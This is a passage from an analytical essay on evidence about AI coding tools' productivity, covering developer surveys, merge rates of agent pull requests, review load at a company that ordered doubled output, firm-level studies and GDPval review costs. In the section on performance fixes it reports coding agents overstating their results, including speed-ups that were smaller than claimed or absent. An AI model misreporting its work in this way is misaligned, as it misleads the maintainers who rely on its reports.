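METR's own survey gives further reason for caution. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's staff, who knew the earlier result best, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic than the others, or they may have overcorrected, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could find public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value.

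The survey's respondents put the value of AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times. This almost exactly matches what the developers in METR's trial forecast at that time, a 24% time saving, which would make them 1.32 times as fast. The trial found that they worked 0.84 times as fast with AI. The two groups did different work, so the respondents may have gained from AI even though the developers lost time. But the respondents' answers would look the same if they had overestimated the benefit as the developers did.

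After the trial, its developers believed they had been 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they had been 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the 2026 survey overstated the value of their work by as much, the 1.4 to 2 times they reported would fall to between 0.9 and 1.3. This correction is crude, because it rests on 16 people using tools a year older, and there is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same size. Still, a median answer of 1.4 is not enough to establish that the typical respondent gained anything, though an answer of 2 probably is.

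METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR treats this as weak evidence of a productivity gain because employers receive most of the value of the work and the question was hypothetical. It suggests that a future survey make the question real by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month.

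## Are AI-written changes accepted in real projects, and who reviews them?

Trials can time people at work, but they cover few developers and increasingly miss the heaviest users of AI. GitHub has a much larger record, because anyone can see which pull requests a public project's maintainers merged. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the main code, resembles a benchmark score for real projects, except that nobody sets the tasks or controls which attempts count.

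### What a merge rate counts

People presumably give an AI the work they expect it to do well. Agents also differ in when their work first appears as a pull request. GitHub Copilot's coding agent opens its pull request before it has finished the job, so a failed run leaves an unmerged pull request. Developers mostly run Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, where they can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

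Suppose two agents each make ten attempts and get five right. The first agent's user opens a pull request for every attempt, and maintainers merge the five good ones, so the merge rate is 50%. The second agent's user checks the attempts first and discards four of the five bad ones. Maintainers then merge five of the remaining six, so the merge rate is 83%. The second agent is no better than the first, but its merge rate is higher because it leaves out the checking its user did.

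The merge rate also depends on how open pull requests are counted, since many stay open for months. In one early sample, maintainers had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32.1%, and the rest were still open. Leaving out the open ones raises the merge rate to 54%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also required a review or comment from someone other than the pull request's creator, and reported a merge rate of 68.0% for Copilot over an overlapping period.

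Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a release with 932,791 pull requests, of which only 33,596 come from projects with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity on GitHub). The dataset identifies AI-written changes by marks that agents leave, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Changes that people wrote with AI but submitted without such a mark count as human, so the merge rates for human changes probably include some AI-written work.

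### Acceptance by agent and type of change

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), the first analysis of the dataset, compared 7,122 agent pull requests with about 6,600 human ones from popular projects, up to June 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted closed pull requests in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025. The most recent rates come from *Coding Agents*, Amplifying's online tracker of agents on GitHub.

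| Author | Merged, of all opened, to June 2025 | Merged, of those closed, to June 2025 | Median time to merge, to June 2025 | Merged, of those closed, Python projects, to November 2025 | Merged, Amplifying's tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 83% | 3.9 hours | – | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours | 90% | 87.1% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% | 6.9 hours | 76% | 91.5% |
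| Cursor | 51.4% | 71% | 2.4 hours | 54% | 66.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% | 2.2 hours | 38% | 61.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54% | 17.2 hours | 69% | 80.5% |

In mid-2025, people's pull requests were merged at a higher rate than any agent's. For every agent except Cursor, Amplifying's 2026 merge rates are higher than the mid-2025 rates for closed pull requests, but they cover different projects, so they don't show how much the agents improved. Averages across agents are even less informative. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data give an overall merge rate of 77%, but Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests, and the other four agents together reach only about 55%.

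Acceptance also depends on the type of change. Li and colleagues found that maintainers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of people's. Mistakes in documentation rarely break a program, so these changes are less risky to accept. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of people's. Without it, Codex's merge rate falls from 65% to about 59% while people's stays at about 77%, so the gap widens from about 12 points to 18. The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the differences between agents, though, because in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex had the highest acceptance rate of the five agents in most categories.

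A fairer comparison uses changes from the same people in the same projects. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, a lower rate than for human pull requests by the same people in the same projects, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% were merged without further changes. So out of 100 pull requests, about 46 were merged as submitted, 38 were merged after more work, and 16 were not merged. Human changes often need revision too, so the 38 don't all reflect a weakness of the AI, but revising each one took time that a benchmark would not count.

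Li and colleagues compared the low merge rates of AI-written pull requests in mid-2025 with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 77% of human-written pull requests were merged, and projects reject many pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code.

### Why projects turn changes down

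Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) read 600 rejected agent pull requests for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and found that 228 had closed with no meaningful human response and 142 duplicated an existing pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes only 35.7% of the rejections it covers to clear failures by the agent and finds no visible reason for about a third. Some rejected pull requests were experiments that nobody meant to merge, according to *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 23 cases in which the agent never did the job, including a Copilot run that stopped because it had reached its usage limit.

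If maintainers merge 57 of an agent's 100 pull requests and 35.7% of the rejections are the agent's fault, about 15 pull requests clearly failed and the other 28 reveal little about quality. The share of acceptable work could then be anywhere from 57% to 85%. A pull request rejected as a duplicate still wasted effort, and it is a failure of specification, whoever was responsible, because somebody started an agent without finding out whether the job still needed doing.

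Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 fixes in which an agent tried to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those that had closed, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The reasons they did give sometimes rested on knowledge the agent lacked. In the GitButler project, Copilot built a new component to remember a user's name and email so the program wouldn't keep looking them up. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could do this. In another project, Copilot postponed some slow loading until the program's first command, and reported that start-up time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied that the first command always runs, so users would wait just as long.

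The agent's record in a project predicted acceptance better than most features of the fix. Maintainers merged between 31% and 37% of fixes where the agent's record was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. Adding tests made no detectable difference to acceptance. Merge rates therefore partly measure how willing a project is to take AI-written work, and that willingness could rise without the work improving.

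### Who does the reviewing

Li and colleagues found that on popular projects in mid-2025, 58% of pull requests by agents and 75% of those by people had no recorded review. AI reviewers have since become common. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 69.9% of 9,616 agent pull requests had either no recorded review or only AI reviews.

Later figures differ on how often people review AI-written changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, and that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the roughly 14% found for human-written ones. Amplifying's *Autonomy* puts the share without a human reviewer at 44.3%, though based on only 230 merged pull requests.

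Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify the developer who started the agent. If that developer reads the agent's code and merges it, one researcher can count this as human review and another as an author approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only one to examine 21.5% of human pull requests. They also found that agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depending on which definition is used. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study of 25,264 agent pull requests in which one developer usually did both the reviewing and the fixing.

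Productivity measures should include the time spent checking, no matter who does it. A second reader matters because someone who didn't write the request may notice that the request itself was wrong.

Reviewing an agent's work also involves telling the agent what to do next. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. In these projects, as in the scikit-learn case, people are still specifying the change while they review it.

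*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in the projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents wrote about as much code as before, tested slightly more, and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer. The comparison would miss an effect of AI that reached both groups, for example if developers in the comparison projects were using AI privately.

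### A company that ordered a doubling

Public projects show little about paid teams, where managers set targets and colleagues have to review each other's work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

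The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

Other things changed at the company in those months, so the raw increase doesn't show what AI contributed. He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using AI at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the target alone made everyone open 10% more pull requests in some month, that 10% drops out of the estimate. Their preferred model is

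log y = α + γ + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × log(1 + C)

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, α is a constant for that developer, and γ is a constant for that month. Adopted is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. The estimate of β₁ is 0.11, which means a developer opens about 12% more pull requests as soon as they start using AI. The estimate of β₂ is 0.025, so each doubling of accumulated lines is associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together multiply the number of pull requests by 1.46.

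The rest of the doubling reached everyone at about the same time, in early 2026. It may also have come from AI, through better models or automated reviewers, or from something unrelated. If the model is right, the total effect of AI is therefore between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. The largest part of that effect, the gain from accumulated use, is only an association, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

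He and colleagues found little sign that a public target led people to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. However, AI-written code may be wordier, and the records don't show how much the added code achieved. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases and by a statistically insignificant 12% in those created before 2022. METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in mature projects.

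### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviews went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, overtaking human reviews soon after the order. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at roughly half. Scaling these shares by the growth in volume gives approximate totals:

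| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

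The careful reviews that remained did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 73 hours from first commit to closing in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass its human reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

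Despite this, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) stayed roughly flat as a share of the total, declining slightly. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

### Cheaper checking or a hidden cost

Perhaps the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. Reviewers were already approving half of all pull requests without comment before the order, and automated reviewers may catch many of the mistakes that people used to catch. What developers did after merging gives this view some support. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other work, but they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not unusually occupied with repairs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues likewise found that merged agent pull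 requests in public projects were about as likely to introduce bugs as human ones, or less likely.

Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work at He and colleagues' company, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Nobody knows how many of these fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced. If every fix beyond the general rate of growth did, those repairs would make up about 6% of pull requests, and removing them would lower the gain only from 1.8 to 1.7 times.

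These measures can only detect faults that somebody noticed, and a developer reverts a change only if undoing it is easier than patching it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They interpret the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which does not rule out a gradual one.

Faults in merged performance fixes can go unnoticed, and a fix that doesn't speed up the software can stay in a codebase for years without anyone reverting it. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, 3 delivered less than the agent had reported, and 9 had no significant benefit or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. In one merged fix, an agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers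 looked at it and merged it in just over an hour, and neither reported repeating the measurement.

There is also some evidence that agents' code needs more upkeep. Projects later removed 7.33% of the code that agents added and 4.10% of the code that people added, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises research in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. Code is not always removed because it is faulty, and AI may do some of the later work too.

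Silent approval also fits the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which people check too little because they bear only part of the harm from a missed error. But to cancel a 1.46-fold gain, the later work caused by missed errors would have to take up almost a third of developers' time, and the company's data show no sign of that by April 2026. A smaller amount of later work is quite possible, and it might take longer to appear than the ten months between the order and the end of the data.

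Other companies can probably expect less. He and colleagues call the site "unusually favorable" because it had enthusiastic leaders, unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases. They consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Claude Code alone cost the company $856 per active developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, not counting anyone's time.

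## Does more code become more finished software?

The company in the last section doubled its merged pull requests, but users gain nothing from a merged change until somebody releases it. Two teams of economists have tracked code beyond merging, one using public projects on GitHub and the other using the internal records of 718 firms. Both found much larger increases in code than in finished software, though neither has a good measure of the software's value.

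### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, rather than with a non-user from the same months, because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. The earlier developer also had to have submitted a pull request on the matching date, since people often try new tools when they are busy.

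They then measured each person's weekly output against that person's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Suppose a developer goes from four commits a week to eight, a rise of 100%, while the matched developer goes from four to 4.4, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect for that pair is the difference, 90 percentage points. The main estimates average these differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

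The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
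| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The best-known results add these separate estimates together. They show commits rising by about 40%, 140% and 180% with successive generations of tools, and releases rising by 30%. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study did not follow anyone through all three generations. Multiplying the effects would give about 280% for commits and 33% for releases, so the gap between the two appears with either method. But both methods assume that agents add their full effect on top of earlier tools, whereas *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that agents sped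 up work mainly in projects where they were the first AI tool.

With interactive agents, commits rose 109% and releases rose 20%, so the pass-through (the share of a gain that survives to a later stage) was a little under a fifth. The pass-through from lines of code to releases was less than 3%, but lines are a poor starting point because agents write wordier code than people do, which doesn't affect counts of commits or releases.

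The percentages also give less active developers as much weight as more active ones. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, gained 217% from interactive agents, while the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, gained 62%. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, well below the 109% in the table.

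The release figures are the weakest part of the table. A percentage change needs a starting level above zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to drop everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters and excluded anyone whose first release came about because of AI. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by about 1% or less among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Autonomous agents have no release figure because they cannot publish releases themselves. If their pull requests helped people release more often, that gain should be in the figure for interactive agents, which includes people who used both kinds.

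### Were the adopters just busy?

Someone who is about to do a lot of coding has a reason to get a new tool, and a study could then credit the tool with work that would have happened anyway. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, but soon fell back. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, commits settled about 23% above their earlier level. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias, far below the 109% gain from interactive agents.

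Two further patterns suggest that AI caused most of the rise. Adopters and their matches were on similar trends before adoption. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain held steady through two model versions, then climbed sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Busy periods would be unlikely to follow a model's release date so closely. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool had no significant update during the study, showed no such climb.

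Demirer and colleagues also say their autocomplete result agrees with earlier field experiments, but the agreement is loose. Those experiments found 26% more completed pull requests, whereas this study found 36% more commits and only 11% more pull requests.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution in their layered model from autocomplete alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any gain at later stages must have been passed on from that stage. Agents help at several stages at once, which makes it impossible to separate their direct help at a stage from the gains passed on from earlier ones.

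The researchers started with the 228% rise in lines of code and passed it through the model five times, once for each later stage. They then looked for the values of θ and the elasticity that came closest to the measured gains. θ, the response to extra material, mainly sets how fast the gain fades overall, and the elasticity sets where the loss falls. When the elasticity is low, most of the gain disappears at the first step. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25. With those values, the model gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% for files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, compared with measured gains of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

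That is a good fit, but the low elasticity depends almost entirely on the drop from lines to files. If the fit starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 (with θ at about 0.65) matches the remaining stages about as well as 0.25 does. The difference matters because an elasticity of 1 puts no ceiling on what more code can achieve. If part of the 228% was padding, the true elasticity could be much higher than 0.25. Demirer and colleagues think padding is unlikely with autocomplete, since the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They also describe the model as highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the real production process.

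If interactive agents helped only by writing more code, the fitted model would predict 58% more files and 9% more releases. Demirer and colleagues measured increases of 187% and 20%. More than half of the rise in releases therefore seems to come from help with later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer.

### More apps, but no more use

Developers can release software that nobody wants, so Demirer and colleagues looked at what reached users. They collected monthly records from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

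New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Google Play apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

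Total use of new apps did not rise. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google Play and Chrome) over the first three months. These totals were flat on Apple and Google Play and continued to fall on Chrome. The share of new apps with almost no audience also grew. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% at the start of 2025 to about 86%. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

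Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little, either by attracting new use or by matching their needs better. The flat totals are good evidence that the apps attracted little new use, but the conclusion about better matches is less certain. If monthly App Store releases doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would reach ten ratings than before. Some people may therefore have found an app that suits them better without spending more time on apps.

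The flat totals also have two possible causes that the data cannot separate. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because easier coding lets people publish ideas that weren't worth the trouble before. Or they may be as good as the old ones but compete for the same search rankings and limited attention. In the second case the obstacle is finding an audience, and getting better at specifying and checking code would not remove it.

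### Inside 718 firms

Data from public projects and app stores leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use or for business customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, calendar entries, use of AI tools, and tickets in Jira, a program where teams list work items and mark them done.

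Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all, the same method that He and colleagues used for individual developers. The comparison works if the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because a firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot before it buys a tool, and the time this takes varies for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

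AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages over whole firms. In an earlier post, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for an AI coding tool, however few of its engineers used it. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and write 60% more code, the firm's total rises by 30%.

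They measured finished work by counting completed tickets, which teams close once the code is in use, and completed "epics", the Jira name for whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by enough to distinguish from zero. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% but are compatible with a gain of, say, 7%, so the headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) goes a little too far.

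A flat ticket count would hide real growth if tickets had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. This check accounts for bigger requests, but probably misses more thorough answers to the same request and small jobs that engineers now hand to an agent without writing a ticket.

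### Why review slowed down

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, review time rose by about 49%, requests for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers left more comments. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request was only about 6% longer, which is too little to explain the extra review.

In their model, AI changes the quality of drafts as well as their number, and the two changes have different consequences. Suppose a team submits 40 pull requests a month. Each takes an hour to review, and a fifth need changes and a second hour of review, so the reviewers spend 48 hours. With AI, the team submits 49. If the drafts are as good as before and the reviewers still have 48 hours, they finish 40 and the other nine wait, so AI neither raises nor lowers the team's output.

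Now suppose two fifths of the drafts need changes. The average pull request then takes 1.4 hours to review, so reviewers can get through only 34 of the 49 in their 48 hours. Reviewing all 49 would take about 69 hours. The team writes more code than it did without AI but finishes less. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, extra code may add nothing to output but never reduces it, so the model cannot produce this result.

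More reviewers or reviewing hours would relieve a review bottleneck caused only by the volume of code. If the drafts are the problem, an AI that wrote cleaner ones would relieve it with the same reviewers. A benchmark that counts passing tests would hardly measure that improvement, and the METR maintainers' complaints about verbose code that ignored a project's conventions suggest there is much room for it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* adds some independent support. It found that code complexity rose by about 39% in projects that adopted agents, and more complex code is usually harder to review.

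This explanation is uncertain. If review time means the time from submission to approval, as it often does, some of the 49% is waiting rather than work. Reviewers may also request more changes because they have become stricter with code they know an AI wrote. The finding is also specific to agents. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version of the research with 500 companies, said that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

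### Employment

If AI lets engineers write more code but firms don't finish more work, firms might employ fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total or engineering employment after firms adopted agents. They measured total employment from LinkedIn profiles and engineering employment from the number of active workers in Jellyfish. Their estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

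If firms had kept their pull requests at the old level and reduced their engineers to match the 23% gain, they would have employed about 19% fewer. The second limit rules out a cut that large, but it still allows a substantial one. Firms may also be slow to change their headcount, and some may have held back hiring in anticipation of AI before they adopted it. This method would not count that effect because it would appear before the adoption date.

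### What the studies could have missed

Neither research team assigned AI at random, and the results depend heavily on the comparison used. Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that Jellyfish's own analysis of 20 million pull requests found about twice as many at teams with high AI adoption. Using the same company's data, Chen and Stratton estimate a 23% increase. Teams that use AI heavily probably do gain more than the average adopter, but they may also have been more productive to begin with. A similar bias could remain in Chen and Stratton's estimates, in either direction. Fast-growing firms may adopt AI early, which would exaggerate the gains, or firms may turn to it when work is piling up, which would hide them.

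Releases and tickets are rough measures of value. A project that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year even if AI doubles what goes into each one. Demirer and colleagues have no direct measure of software quality, and their estimates for developers come only from public projects. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, they found that public records identified 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent. Those people did 73% of their agent work in public, but the other three quarters of users may work quite differently. The firm records fill part of this gap, but only for companies that pay for Jellyfish's product.

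Firms may also need time to reorganise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit at first and gained later, with the losses concentrated in older businesses. They studied different technologies, used between 2017 and 2021, so the pattern may not hold for AI coding tools. Jellyfish suggests that something similar could be happening in software, because many firms are still learning to use AI and use it mostly for low-risk jobs such as fixing old bugs. It also suggests that engineers spend the time they save on testing and tidying code, which would improve the software without adding features.

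Most of the data predate the strongest agents. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted tools by December 2025, and their data end in March 2026, as do the data in Chen and Stratton's August version. This probably matters, because the gains from Claude Code rose sharply with a single new model. But better models can increase the amount of code faster than the amount of finished software, so it isn't clear that the gap has narrowed since. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a version dated 14 November extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff takes it as evidence that developers produce code faster than they can read it.

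### How a company can still double its merged changes

The two studies followed different groups, dated adoption differently and counted different things as finished, so their agreement makes the shared finding more credible. Their results are also closer than they appear from the raw figures. On GitHub, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so releases rose about 31% as much as pull requests. If the same ratio had held in the 718 firms, where pull requests rose by 23%, completed work would have risen by about 7%, an increase that Chen and Stratton could not rule out.

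Merged pull requests doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, which fits with this. Pull requests are merged before the stages at which most of the gain disappears, and the GitHub estimates for the three generations of tools add up to an even larger rise in pull requests, about 150%. The company also adopted AI tools unusually keenly, while many of the 718 firms may have bought licences and used them little. Much of the company's increase came in early 2026, shortly before Chen and Stratton's data end.

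The company also met its target partly by letting more changes skip human review. Firms that kept their old review process would have had longer queues. He and colleagues did not measure releases or what customers received, so their data cannot show how much of the doubling became finished software.

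## Does the same gap appear outside software?

Programming leaves better public records than most desk work. Two benchmarks from late 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, tried to reflect other kinds of paid work more closely. In their first results, the best AI matched or beat professionals on almost half of GDPval's tasks but on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

### GDPval's complete instructions

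Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published scores come from 220 of these.

Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a client quote from a price spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

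Each request has to contain the full context, and an average of five people reviewed each one. The benchmark excludes work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. This design leaves out much of the specification work in these jobs. GPT-5 did worse on shortened prompts, which restored a little of that work by omitting where in the files to find the data and how to approach the problem.

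Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's without being told which is which, and spend over an hour on each comparison. The blinding is imperfect because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's work sometimes included its name. At launch Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Some of the other models' weaknesses were superficial. When the team told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The full set of instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

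### What review costs

A GDPval task takes a professional $361 worth of time on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes $86 worth. GPT-5's attempt costs less than a dollar, which makes it 474 times cheaper than the professional if review is ignored. But if the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the 61% that fall short, the expected cost is 86 + 0.61 × 361 dollars, or about $306 per task, 15% less than doing the task without AI.

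| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up, with review and redoing | Times cheaper, ignoring review | Times cheaper, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |

Each model in the table is slower and more expensive to run than the one above it, but saves the professional more. The AI's speed hardly matters, because even the slowest model takes only a few minutes.

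If the professional keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the work becomes 1.63 times cheaper. That assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is optimistic for tasks the model can't do. But a professional would probably improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers, or nearly 2% of all its answers, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed three in ten of these, one would get through in about every 180 tasks. If each did $10,000 of damage, that would cancel the whole saving of about $54 a task. But professionals make expensive mistakes too, and the calculation also leaves those out.

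### Whole freelance projects

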